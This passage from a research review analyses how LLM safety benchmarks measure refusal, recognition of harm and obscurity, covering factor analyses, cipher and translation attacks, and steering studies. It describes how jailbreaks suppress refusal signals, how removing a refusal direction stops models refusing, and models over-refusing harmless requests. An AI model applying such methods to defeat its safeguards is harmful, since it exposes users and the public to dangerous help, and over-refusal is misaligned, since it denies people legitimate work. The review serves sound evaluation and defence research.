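The same formula would suit a study of disguises. If each "language" were a kind of disguise, γ would be the disguise's general effect and τ would show which requests it made unusually hard to refuse. But the multilingual results show that such an effect may not be obscurity. The request with the highest τ asks how to hot-wire a car, but its Bengali translation, with a τ of 8.2, asks how to warm one up. The judge rated only 43% of the responses to that translation as safe. Another Bengali translation turned a question about selling drugs into one about selling medicine.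 These requests became harder to "pass" because the translation removed or softened the harm. Such cases are outliers, since translation quality accounts for only about 1% of the variation in τ, but an IRT fit to disguised requests could include similar cases wherever a rewrite accidentally changed a request's purpose.

Some of the English requests are doubtful too. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as mostly or wholly harmless, judging by their wording. One asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details, yet refusing it counts as safe.

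Zhang and colleagues also checked whether apparently safe responses came from models that hadn't understood the language. They found a rate of 2.2% in the Grok models, the only family that showed signs of the problem. Removing those responses changed the rate of harmful help by less than one percentage point in each language examined. In a comparison check on GPT-4.1 mini, the rate was 0.32% in Javanese and zero in the other languages. But the check looked for visible signs of confusion, so a model that understood one alarming word and refused would count as having understood the request.

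Zhang and colleagues used factor analysis to decide whether one ability was enough. The method gives each dimension an eigenvalue that reflects how much of the variation it accounts for. On MultiJail, the largest eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second largest, well above the ratio of 3 that they required. On a second dataset, XSafety, the ratio was only 3.31, which they call borderline. After the MultiJail fit, the unexplained parts of the responses were almost uncorrelated, with an average correlation of 0.027 for requests in the same category of harm and 0.004 for requests in different categories.

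This is good evidence that a model which refuses requests about weapons more often than others will usually also refuse more requests about fraud. Zhang and colleagues infer a shared mechanism of refusal. The result is weaker evidence about recognition, because when all the requests are harmful, a lower threshold for refusing and a better ability to recognize harm both increase refusals.

The full IRT model predicted results accurately when some data from the same AI models were available. With a random fifth of the results held back, its AUROC was 0.940. With a whole language held back, its AUROC was 0.875, while the simpler methods that relied on language-specific rates did no better than chance. With a whole family of AI models held back, however, its AUROC fell to 0.834, below the 0.863 achieved by using only how often the other models had passed the same request in the same language.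 The IRT model's extra parameters therefore did not improve predictions for a new developer's models.

### The case for several dimensions

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a broader set of benchmarks and reached a different conclusion. They tested 192 models, of which 134 had a valid score on every item needed for this analysis. They estimated each model's ability separately on each of eight benchmarks, then ran a factor analysis on the 134-by-8 table of estimates.

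A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly. Its RMSEA, a measure of misfit that should be below about 0.06, was 0.32. Two factors explained 69% of the variance and three explained 77%. The three-factor model passed another common test of fit that the two-factor model failed, but neither had an RMSEA below 0.06. The table shows how the benchmarks grouped in the three-factor model.

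| Benchmark | What it mainly rewards | Scoring method | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests in altered styles | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
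| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Search for set phrases | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Responding safely to health requests | Search for set phrases | Contextual harm |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Trained classifier | Truthfulness |
| TruthfulQA | Giving truthful answers | Text-similarity model | Truthfulness |

The number of factors is uncertain. A standard test that compares the data with random numbers supported three factors in one version and two in another. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted models with one to four traits directly to the individual responses. Two traits scored best on a criterion that penalizes extra parameters, but predictions for held-back models improved substantially up to three traits and only slightly with a fourth. They regard "at least two" as the firm conclusion.

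AdvBench, one of the two benchmarks that define the "contextual harm" factor, mostly states the harmful purpose outright. This counts against reading the factor as discernment, which its name might suggest because a hidden purpose often shows only in context. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that the factor names only summarize which benchmarks group together and need more validation. AHB, which comes closest to testing disguised requests, groups with the ordinary harmful requests of HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. If recognizing a disguised purpose were a separate skill on which these models differed a lot, AHB might have separated from those two benchmarks.

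The clearest result is that models which refuse more harmful requests generally also refuse more harmless ones. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89 with each other, and each correlates at between −0.77 and −0.67 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests for over-refusal.

The signal detection equations give a rough idea of what these correlations imply. Suppose that discernment θ and the threshold c are uncorrelated across models, with variances V(θ) and V(c), and that the requests behave like matched ones. The correlation between ability on harmful requests (θ − c) and on harmless ones (θ + c) is then

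[V(θ) − V(c)] / [V(θ) + V(c)].

A correlation of −0.77 to −0.67 requires the threshold's variance to be five to eight times that of discernment. Ability on harmful requests would then correlate with discernment at only 0.34 to 0.41. The benchmarks don't contain matched requests, so these numbers are only indicative, but they suggest that a ranking based on HarmBench alone is weak evidence of which models are better at recognizing harm. In the five models that Wang and colleagues tested, the implied threshold also varies about six times as much as the implied discernment, but the ratio falls to 1.5 without Falcon-H1R.

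The same opposition makes an average safety score hard to interpret. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to recover a composite of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard from 25 adaptively chosen items. The recovered ranking correlated at 0.79 with the full one. The correlation rose to 0.96 when they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores so that refusals raised the score on all three benchmarks. The reversed composite is easier to estimate, but it measures strictness rather than safety because refusing harmless requests raises the score.

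A third study, *BenchMIRT* (2026) from the nonprofit AI research institute Ai2, covers both safety and reasoning. It fits a version of IRT with several traits to the results of 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, ten of which test safety and six general reasoning. The method used no labels for these two types, but the two main dimensions it found match the division. The table gives the correlation of selected benchmark scores with each dimension. Safer models score lower on Ai2's original safety dimension, so the signs in the last column are reversed here.

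| Benchmark | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic questions) | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| HarmBench | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| WildJailbreak (mostly harmful jailbreaks) | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| XSTest (half harmful, half harmless requests) | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ (questions that test for social bias) | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP (dangerous knowledge) | −0.89 | −0.21 |

BBQ and WMDP are safety benchmarks, but their scores mainly track reasoning ability. A low BBQ score may mean that a model confused the people in the question. The strong negative figure for WMDP confirms the concern about Spagliardi and colleagues' biology scale, since models that reason better get more of the dangerous answers right and therefore score as less safe.

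XSTest is the most relevant benchmark for discernment. By the equations above, adding the results for harmful and harmless requests roughly cancels the threshold, so the combined score should be closer to discernment than the score on either half. XSTest's moderate correlation with reasoning would make sense if recognizing a harmless purpose behind alarming words takes some reasoning. Ai2 also found that WildJailbreak's 250 harmless items were more closely associated with reasoning than with safety, while its 2,000 harmful items were associated with safety. But newer and more capable models may also have been trained specifically not to over-refuse, and the correlations alone don't show whether that training or better recognition is responsible.

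### What adding harmless requests does

These studies may differ because one dimension is enough when every request is harmful, but splits into several when harmless requests are added. The results for harmful requests partly support this. MultiJail has one dominant dimension, and five of Ai2's benchmarks made up mainly of harmful requests or jailbreaks correlate at 0.84 to 0.91 with the same safety dimension.

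The five harmful-request benchmarks in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data are less uniform. Their average correlation with one another is 0.57, so a single combined score can capture at least (1 + 4 × 0.57) / 5 = 66% of their variance. The five still fall into three different factors, and harmless requests are not needed to split them.

Adding OR-Bench-Hard to the harmful requests places it at the opposite end of the dimension they already share, rather than creating a new dimension as the other half of the explanation claims. Even when Fonseca Rivera and colleagues allowed only one trait, HarmBench had a loading of +0.92 on it and OR-Bench-Hard had −0.64. A single factor fits their data badly mostly because of the other benchmarks, such as TruthfulQA, which tests something different from refusal.

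Harmless requests are therefore more useful for interpreting the shared dimension than for splitting it. If the dimension mainly measured discernment, models that did well on harmful requests would also do well on harmless ones, and the two loadings would have the same sign. Their signs are opposite, which suggests that the dimension mainly reflects the refusal threshold. Discernment would appear as a further dimension on which both kinds of request load in the same direction, but a suite with a single over-refusal benchmark has little power to detect one. Ai2's association between harmless requests and reasoning may be a trace of that further dimension.

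### Other reasons the studies could disagree

MultiJail's ten languages are unlikely to explain its high eigenvalue ratio. They give models more ways to differ, which should make a single dimension harder to find. XSafety also covers ten languages, but its ratio is much lower.

The choice of models could matter more. Zhang and colleagues' 61 configurations come from only 16 models, and different settings of one model gave nearly the same ability. They repeated parts of their analysis with just the 16 models and got similar results, but they don't report the eigenvalue ratio for that set. The Grok configurations were also much less safe than most others, giving harmful help in 5.3% to 28.1% of responses. A gap between one developer's models and the rest would by itself make scores on different harms correlate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' sample ranges from models with a billion parameters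 to models with about a trillion, so other differences are more likely to show.

Repeated sampling may partly explain why Zhang and colleagues' two datasets differ. They collected ten responses per request on MultiJail but only one on XSafety, and their simulation suggests that single responses can obscure a dominant dimension. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also collected one response per item, but each ability estimate draws on at least 200 items, which averages out much of the noise. Random noise also pulls correlations toward zero, so it can't turn a positive correlation into one of −0.7.

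The studies also apply different standards, though this doesn't seem to explain their disagreement. An eigenvalue ratio shows whether the largest dimension is much larger than the next, while the RMSEA shows whether one dimension leaves too much unexplained, so the same data could pass the first test and fail the second. But in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' analysis, the second factor raised the explained variance from 47% to 69%. The ratio of 47 to the additional 22 is about 2.1, so their data would probably fail Zhang and colleagues' test too, though these percentages are not exactly eigenvalues.

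Differences in scoring are harder to rule out as an explanation for the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues used one judge throughout, whereas Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used whatever method each benchmark prescribed, and the three factors they found correspond to three kinds of scoring. Both benchmarks in the contextual harm factor search for set phrases, both in the truthfulness factor use smaller trained scoring models, and all four in the refusal factor use language models as judges. A model that refuses in unusual words would lose points on both phrase-matching benchmarks, which could create a correlation unrelated to harm. Rescoring the stored responses with one judge would show how much of the three-factor pattern remains. It would be less likely to remove the opposition between HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard, because language models already score both.

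## Experiments that vary the request, the instructions or the model's internal state

Benchmark correlations suggest that language models differ more in how readily they refuse than in how well they recognize harm, but benchmarks differ in too many ways to confirm this. Controlled experiments avoid that problem by changing one thing at a time. If discernment, the refusal threshold and obscurity are separate quantities, an experimenter should be able to change each without changing the others.

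### Making the same task easier or harder to understand

An attack may have a low success rate because the model is confused by the request rather than cautious about it. To distinguish these cases, *Same Outcome, Different Evidence* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) records both attack success and task recovery, which is whether the response treats the harmful task as the one to answer. The researchers wrote 105 harmful tasks in plain English and in six formats that obscure the task, then sent every version to six models. A refusal that names the task counts as recovery, but a translation of the request doesn't, even if it is correct.

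When requests were written in plain English, every model recovered at least 97.1% of the tasks and gave harmful help with fewer than 3%. The obscuring formats produced very different combinations of the two rates. The last column below shows the rate of harmful help divided by the rate of recovery.

| Model and format | Tasks recovered | Harmful help | Harmful help per recovered task |
|---|---|---|---|
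| GPT-4o, plain English | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, constructed language with few words | 15.2% | 2.9% | 19% |
| GPT-4o, simple cipher | 96.2% | 2.9% | 3% |
| GPT-4o, formal notation | 94.3% | 52.4% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, plain English | 99.0% | 1.9% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, constructed language with few words | 72.4% | 56.2% | 78% |

GPT-4o gave harmful help with three of the 105 tasks in the constructed language and three in the cipher, so an IRT model fitted to safety scores would treat the two formats as about equally hard for it. But GPT-4o recovered only 16 tasks in the constructed language, compared with 101 in the cipher, so its low rate of harmful help is good evidence of caution only in the cipher. In the constructed language, it helped with about 19% of the tasks it recovered. That percentage is rough because it rests on three responses. It also assumes that models helped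 only with tasks they had recovered, which is nearly always true, since Jiang and colleagues found 17 exceptions in 6,300 cases.

Recovering a task doesn't show that a model recognized the harm in it. GPT-4o recovered almost every task written in formal notation and still helped with more than half of them. These rates don't show whether it missed the harmful purpose or recognized it and helped anyway.

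To test whether clearer wording changes recovery, Jiang and colleagues also rewrote the constructed-language requests in English at three levels of explicitness. In one example, the vaguest version asks for a text about giving money to a local official to get what one wants, and the clearest asks how to bribe an official. Recovery was higher for the clearest version than for the vaguest in all six models, by between 15.2 points (DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Max) and 41.0 points (Claude Opus 4.5). Harmful help did not change in a consistent direction across the models.

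That mixed result makes sense if explicit wording has two opposing effects. The word "bribe" makes the task clear, which makes harmful help possible, but it also makes clear that the task is a crime, which makes refusal more likely. Suppose a model understands 50% of the vague requests and refuses 60% of those, so it gives harmful help with 20%. If it understands 90% of the explicit requests and refuses 70% of those, harmful help rises to 27%. If it refuses 90% of those instead, harmful help falls to 9%. The experiment therefore shows that recovery and harmful help can change separately, but it doesn't isolate the effect of obscurity, because each rewording changed both how clear the task was and how clear the harm was.

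The scoring rules may account for part of the rise in recovery. The judge counts a bare refusal such as "I can't help with that" as recovery when an English request is explicit and unambiguous, but may not when the request is vague. In the constructed language, a refusal counts only if it names the task, which lowers recovery and raises the values in the last column of the table.

The judge is also fairly unreliable on the constructed language. Two people scored the same responses and agreed about recovery in 74% to 82% of cases. One found that Gemini 3 Flash had recovered 41.9% of the tasks and the other found 44.8%, both well below the judge's 72.4%. For GPT-4o they found 21.0% and 13.3%, so its recovery was low regardless of who scored it. No one checked the cipher responses in this way.

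Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 returned blocked or empty output for all 105 requests in the cipher, so these responses never reached the judge. Jiang and colleagues count them as neither recovery nor harmful help and report them separately. An ordinary safety benchmark would record them as passes, which would raise each model's estimated ability in an IRT fit.

Comprehension failures matter most for small models. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) finds that four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered 99.2% of goals in English but 10.0% to 48.4% across four languages with less training data. In an audit of 200 of their harmless answers in Chinese and Hindi, 40.0% were genuine refusals, and 51.5% were unusable answers or objections to the language. Among larger models, genuine refusal was the most common category in every language.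 In a table that mixes small and large models, some passes would therefore reflect refusals and others comprehension failures.

A judge can also check directly whether the model recognized the harm. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), an audit of models that accept images and text, gives the judge a description of the hazard when one exists and asks whether the response names the hazard, alludes to it or warns about it. A response can count as recognition even if the model then helps with the request, but a bare refusal counts as a miss because it doesn't show that the model understood why the request was unsafe.

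This rule is closer to what the conjunctive model requires, but it misses cases where a model notices the hazard and helps without mentioning it. It also scores a bare refusal of an explicit English request the opposite way to Jiang and colleagues' rule. A bare refusal is weak evidence for or against recognition, so an evaluator fitting the conjunctive model would do better to leave the recognition cell blank for that response.

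### Changing the purpose and keeping the task

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) varies the purpose of a request while keeping the task the same. It contains 115 sets of requests, each with a benign version, a malicious version, a dual-use version that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful goal, and four paraphrases of the dual-use version, for 805 requests in all. GPT-5.4 wrote the requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 filtered them, and four people checked the result. They agreed that all three versions in every retained set were about the same topic.

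This is close to the matched requests that the signal detection equations require, but Uppaal and colleagues scored the responses differently, by rating how harmful and how helpful each one was. They tested 20 models. Mean Safety is the share of responses that are safe. Triplet Safety is the share of sets in which the responses to all three versions are safe. Suppose two models each respond to 100 sets, and 30 of each model's 300 responses are unsafe, so both have a Mean Safety of 90%. If one model's unsafe responses are all in the same 10 sets, its Triplet Safety is 90%. If the other's are in 30 different sets, its Triplet Safety is 70%. GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 8B had similar Mean Safety, but GPT-5.4 had higher Triplet Safety.

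A model that refused every request would get 100% on both scores, so neither measures discernment. Uppaal and colleagues therefore also report utility, which is the helpfulness of a response if it is safe and zero if it isn't. The best model, GPT-5.4, averaged 0.56 out of 1, and the average across models was 0.42. Utility penalizes refusals of benign requests, but it combines recognition, caution and skill at the task in one number. Estimating d′ and the threshold would require running the models again and recording which benign and malicious requests each one refused.

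Even that would reveal little about the dual-use requests, because models almost never refused them. Uppaal and colleagues sorted the responses by the kind of help each one contained.

| Response to a dual-use request | Share of responses | Share of these that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| General discussion of the topic | 22.0% | 58.1% |
| Concrete help with a safer version of the task | 54.2% | 18.7% |
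| Direct answer | 21.6% | 52.1% |

Refusals made up the remaining 2% or so. A table of refusals would have almost no variation for these requests, although models clearly differed in how they handled them. A judge also shouldn't treat a vague answer as a sign that the model recognized harmful intent, since general discussions were unsafe at least as often as direct answers.

About a third of the responses to dual-use requests were unsafe. Uppaal and colleagues used the paraphrases to test whether wording mattered. Averaged across models, all five wordings received safe responses in 53% of the sets and unsafe responses in 21%. The other 25% were mixed. Uppaal and colleagues interpret this as a sign of instability, but about 86% of sets would be mixed if a third of responses were unsafe and the five outcomes in a set were unrelated. The choice of task and model therefore matters much more than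 the choice among paraphrases. Some of the mixed sets could also be due to chance, because many of the models ran with randomness in their output.

Five paraphrases of one request therefore give an IRT fit much less information than five different requests, so treating them as separate items would make the estimates look more precise than they are.

Uppaal and colleagues also tried to separate recognition from behavior directly. Whenever a model gave an unsafe response to a dual-use request, they showed it the request again, without its response, and asked whether the right strategy was an unrestricted answer, a constrained answer or a refusal. If the model chose an unrestricted answer, they called the original response a detection failure. Otherwise they called it an execution failure, since the model could recognize that some restraint was needed. Both kinds were common, and the mix varied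 widely between models. GPT-5.4's failures were more often execution failures. Even models with similar shares of unsafe responses could have quite different mixes, as the conjunctive model predicts when recognition and willingness vary separately.

The method probably overstates recognition, because asking about restraint suggests that it may be needed. A model that always recommended a constrained answer would have no detection failures, even if its judgment were poor. Asking the same question about the benign versions would identify such a model. An overall recognition rate would also require asking it after safe responses, not only unsafe ones.

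Dual-use requests also differ from disguised ones because their purpose is uncertain even to a careful reader, who might find the harmful purpose of a disguised request. Dual-use requests therefore measure how models act under ambiguity, and their difficulty doesn't reflect how well a harmful purpose is hidden. The judge was also least accurate on these requests. Its harm ratings of one model's responses, on a scale from 0 to 3, differed from the average human rating by 0.78 for dual-use requests, compared with 0.17 for benign ones and 0.21 for malicious ones.

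### Changing the instructions and keeping the requests

The refusal threshold is easier to change than obscurity, because an experimenter can keep the same requests and change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 system prompts covering eight kinds of instruction, such as to answer directly, to refuse unsafe requests or to ask a question when intent is unclear. They wrote each kind at three levels of clarity, from a vague priority to explicit conditions with a default for doubtful cases, and used three wordings for each combination. They tested 13 models and computed d′ and c for every combination of kind and clarity.

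The table gives each factor's partial η², which is the share of the variation it accounts for after setting aside the variation due to the other factors.

| Factor | Effect on d′ | Effect on the threshold c |
|---|---|---|
| Which model it is | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Kind of instruction | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity of instruction | 0.014 | 0.188 |

Instructions changed the threshold, c, much more than they changed d′. The average c was 0.553 when models were told to answer directly and 0.302 when they were told to refuse unsafe requests, and it was lower for all 13 models in the second case. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, this change would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 7%. Greater clarity also lowered c, from 0.506 to 0.363, while the average d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

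The choice of model, rather than the instructions, accounts for most of the variation in both d′ and the threshold. This is fairly good news for an IRT fit, since it suggests that a model has a characteristic threshold that an evaluator can estimate, as long as every model receives the same instructions.

The small effect on d′ may come from how clarifying questions are scored rather than from a change in discernment. Average d′ was 2.46 under the instruction to answer directly and 2.28 under the instruction to ask clarifying questions. Clarifying questions made up 47.4% of all responses under the latter and 32.3% under the other instructions. Because they count as non-refusals, a model that detected possible harm and asked about the user's purpose would get a lower d′.

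An unequal spread of suspicion could have a similar effect. With a slope of 0.6, as in the earlier example, the change in c from 0.553 to 0.302 would lower d′ by about 0.13 even if discernment stayed the same. The largest difference that Gupta and Tanwisuth report between two kinds of instruction is only 0.21.

The results for the newest models are much less certain. Ten open-weight models responded to 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received only 28 to 30 requests each. Only eight of the 28 requests that every model received are harmful. Across three wordings, each estimate therefore uses 24 responses to harmful requests, and a single miss would lower a perfect model's d′ by 0.5. The main finding doesn't depend on these three models, however. Among the other ten, the kind of instruction had an effect of 0.063 on d′ and 0.360 on the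 threshold.

A change that carries no instruction can also move the threshold. Zhang and colleagues tested models that accept images by attaching a blank white picture to each of 1,974 requests. The threshold shifted clearly in 17 of 22 model settings, becoming stricter in ten and looser in seven. It moved more than d′ in 16 of the 22. d′ showed no clear change in 11 settings, fell in eight and rose in three. Qwen3-VL-2B became much stricter, with its refusal rate rising from 90.1% to 96.8% on harmful requests and from 40.0% to 74.1% on harmless ones.

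Qwen3-VL-2B's d′ fell from 1.54 to 1.21 under the equal-spread formula. But a threshold shift alone would also produce this drop if the slope were 0.63, since z(H) rose by 0.57 and z(FA) by 0.90. The same calculation gives a slope of about 1.5 for MiMo-VL-7B-RL with reasoning off, so no single correction would suit every model. To tell whether discernment changed, an evaluator would have to estimate each model's slope by moving its threshold to several positions.

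### Placing the evidence on a known scale

Such estimates would be easier if the evidence in each request had a known strength. In Dong and colleagues' tool-use test, the rule gives each question a score x from −3 to 3 for how much the tool would help, and the right answer is "Yes" when x is above zero. They then fitted, for each of 44 models,

P(Yes) = σ(a(x − τ)).

The curve has the same form as the two-parameter model, but the position of each question is known in advance, and both a and τ describe the language model. The slope a is its sensitivity, and the crossing point τ is the score at which it answers "Yes" half the time. A positive τ means that the language model is biased against acting.

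Dong and colleagues changed these two numbers in different ways. They steered each model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal state as it ran, then trained an unsteered copy to imitate the steered one. They trained other copies on the correct answers. The results for two of their four models follow.

| Model and training | Slope a | Crossing point τ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 0.47 | 2.33 | 60% |
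| Qwen3-8B, imitating the steered model | 0.55 | −2.11 | 64% |
| Qwen3-8B, correct answers | 1.09 | −0.02 | 78% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 0.75 | 1.88 | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, imitating the steered model | 0.73 | 0.86 | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, correct answers | 1.22 | 0.18 | 83% |

Imitation moved the crossing point (the threshold) without significantly changing the slope (the sensitivity) in any of the four models. A stricter test confirmed that the slope had barely changed in two of them but was inconclusive for the other two. Training on correct answers changed both the threshold and the sensitivity, so the study has no method that changes sensitivity alone.

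The crossing point also depends on how perceptive the model is, not just on its threshold. Dong and colleagues found that it follows c/d′ almost exactly, with τ ≈ 3.22c/d′ − 0.09. If c stays at 0.5 while d′ rises from 1 to 2, τ falls from 1.52 to 0.72, so a model can appear less reluctant just because it has become more perceptive. Moving the crossing point shifted c toward action on all 23 combinations of model and outside benchmark that they scored. But much of the shift may be a preference for the word "Yes", because most of it changed sign when they reversed the question so that "No" meant acting.

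Models' answers depended on whether a tool would help, but hardly on how much it would help. The share of "Yes" answers jumped between scores of −1 and 0 and was nearly flat on either side. A step function predicted the answers as well as the smooth curve did. If models respond to clues about a harmful purpose in the same way, requests may fall into a few groups instead of varying continuously in how obscure that purpose is. The fitted difficulty b would then exaggerate the differences within each group.

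No one has built a comparable scale for hidden purposes. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* sorts 300 requests into five levels, but by how harmful they are rather than how well they hide their purpose.

### Finding harm and refusal inside the model

All the evidence so far comes from what models write. Researchers with access to a model's weights can also look at its activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token (a word or part of a word). To find a direction for some property, they average the activations separately for requests with and without it, then subtract one average from the other. They can then add the direction to the activations or remove it while the model runs, to see how the responses change.

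*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) compared the internal activations of 13 open-weight models on harmful and harmless instructions to find one direction in each model. Removing the direction made the models stop refusing most harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With it added, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The models normally refused nearly all of the harmful instructions and accepted the harmless ones, so the comparison couldn't show whether the direction represented harm or refusal. The results are therefore not clear support for a single dimension of safety.

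Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful instructions that models accepted and harmless ones that they refused. They compared the models' activations at two points in the prompt. Activations for accepted harmful instructions resembled those for other harmful instructions at the last token of the user's instruction, but resembled those for other accepted instructions at the end of the prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn. They extracted a harmfulness direction at the earlier point and a refusal direction at the later one. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

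Adding either direction can make a model refuse, so refusals alone couldn't show that the two have different functions. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked models to answer "Certainly" if a request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. The table shows how steering changed the answers in their examples.

| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
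| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

If the refusal direction represented the model's judgment of harm, adding it in the bomb example should have reinforced "Certainly". But the answer changed to "No", which denies the harm and sounds like a refusal. The cake example is less informative because "No" is both the correct answer and a refusal word, so the result fits either explanation. Together, the bomb result and the effect of the harmfulness direction are the clearest experimental evidence that recognizing harm and refusing are partly separate inside a model.

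Some jailbreaks appear to exploit the separation between a model's harmfulness and refusal signals. In an online account of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues report that jailbreaks generally weakened the refusal signal, while some left the harmfulness signal strong. Their detector, which classifies requests by the harmfulness signal, was 75% accurate on persuasive jailbreaks of Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

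A follow-up, *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026), examined three kinds of successful jailbreak in Llama 3.1 8B. The first suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact, the second suppressed the harmfulness signal, and the third suppressed both. In the terms used here, the first kind mainly affects willingness, and the second comes closest to raising obscurity. If this held for a wider range of jailbreaks, it would explain why a single difficulty estimate can't measure how well a request hides its purpose.

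In the second kind, the refusal signal was active and the models complied anyway, so the two directions do not fully explain the decision. Chua and colleagues also found that a harmfulness signal could reappear while the model was writing its response, even when it had been absent at the end of the prompt. Recognition may therefore come too late to affect how the response begins. An evaluator who records recognition would have to specify when it is measured, since a request that counts as missed at the end of the prompt could count as recognized during the response.

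Chua and colleagues then trained models so that the two signals would occur together. Average attack success fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75 in Qwen 2.5 7B, and over-refusal also fell. Because both kinds of error fell, d′ rose. The training was meant to make models act on harm they already recognized. If it did only that, d′ rose without any improvement in recognition. Even a d′ from perfectly matched requests would then measure how well a model's refusals track harm, which is not quite the same as discernment. But the training also used examples of harmful and harmless requests, so it may have improved recognition as well.

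*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds more than two directions, with a different one for each of 11 categories of refusal. These categories include refusals for lack of ability as well as for safety. But steering along any of the directions produces much the same trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much. Many internal directions can therefore look like one dimension in a table of refusals, so a good one-dimensional fit doesn't show that a single internal mechanism produced the refusals.

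Models may also differ in which signals their refusals depend on. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, copied parts of the internal state between 42 pairs of matched requests in OLMo-3 7B. Refusal depended on a narrow signal of harm, whereas moral judgment drew on a much broader set. Removing the refusal direction cut refusals from 25% to zero but left moral judgment almost unchanged, with scores of 0.73 and 0.75. In a less thorough comparison, Llama 3.1 8B's refusals seemed to draw on the broader moral signals. If so, an obscured request that hid one kind of clue could be hard for one model and easy for another, and no single value of the difficulty parameter b would describe it.

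The main weakness of this evidence is that a direction may reflect wording instead of meaning. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested classifiers trained on models' activations to detect harmful requests. For Gemma 3 4B, two of the classifiers were about 99% accurate on data like their training data, but only 7.5% to 34.2% accurate on harmful requests from two other benchmarks. This problem would be worst for disguised requests, which tend to avoid the usual harmful wording. A low harmfulness reading might mean the model missed the harmful purpose, or only that the direction doesn't work for that kind of request. Steering experiments are stronger evidence than classification because they change the model's judgment. However, they used undisguised requests, so they don't show that the reading is accurate for disguised ones.

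Internal readings from different models also have no common scale, because each model has its own activations and directions. An IRT fit could still use the readings if the evaluator turned each one into a yes-or-no record of recognition, with a cutoff chosen separately for each model on matched requests. Taking the readings requires access to the weights, which outside evaluators don't have for most leading models.

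### What each intervention isolates

| Intervention | What it changes most directly | Main confound that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Making a request more explicit | Task recovery | Clearer wording also reveals the harm |
| Changing the purpose of a fixed task | The appropriate response | Safety scores combine recognition with caution |
| Asking a model to choose a strategy afterwards | The record of recognition | The question can itself prompt suspicion |
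| Changing the system prompt | The refusal threshold | Clarifying questions and safe help count as non-refusals |
| Steering toward action | The crossing point | A preference for the word "Yes" |
| Steering the harmfulness direction | The model's judgment of harm | The direction may depend on wording |
| Steering the refusal direction | Readiness to refuse | The direction may favor refusal words in any context |

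The threshold is the easiest of the three quantities to move on its own. System prompts, blank images and steering all shift it while changing sensitivity comparatively little, although the steering result comes from tool use. The evidence that recognition is a separate quantity is weaker, since the best of it comes from steering a few open-weight models on undisguised requests. The evidence for obscurity is weakest, because none of these experiments disguised the same purpose to different degrees while keeping the task equally easy to understand.

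## Rating studies that ask for a judgment directly

An evaluator can ask people or language models how harmful a text is instead of inferring recognition from refusals. Raters don't have to decide whether to help, so their willingness to refuse doesn't affect their answers. But raters differ in how readily they call something harmful, so ratings, like refusals, depend on both the ability to recognize harm and the threshold for reporting it.

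### Giving each rater a parameter

The most developed method comes from research on hate speech. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, collected about 50,000 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. They paid 11,143 crowdworkers to answer ten questions about the comments, such as whether a comment insulted a group or called for violence against it. Most questions had five ordered answers. The analysis used a faceted Rasch model, which adds a parameter for the rater:

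log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ.

Here pₖ is the chance that the rater picks answer k, and higher values of k indicate more hateful content. The comment's hatefulness is θ, the question's difficulty is δ, and the rater's severity is α. The last term, τₖ, is the difficulty of moving up from answer k − 1 to answer k. In this model θ describes the text, whereas in earlier sections it described a language model. "Severity" is a confusing name, because a rater with a high α needs more evidence before picking a more hateful answer. α plays the same role as the refusal threshold.

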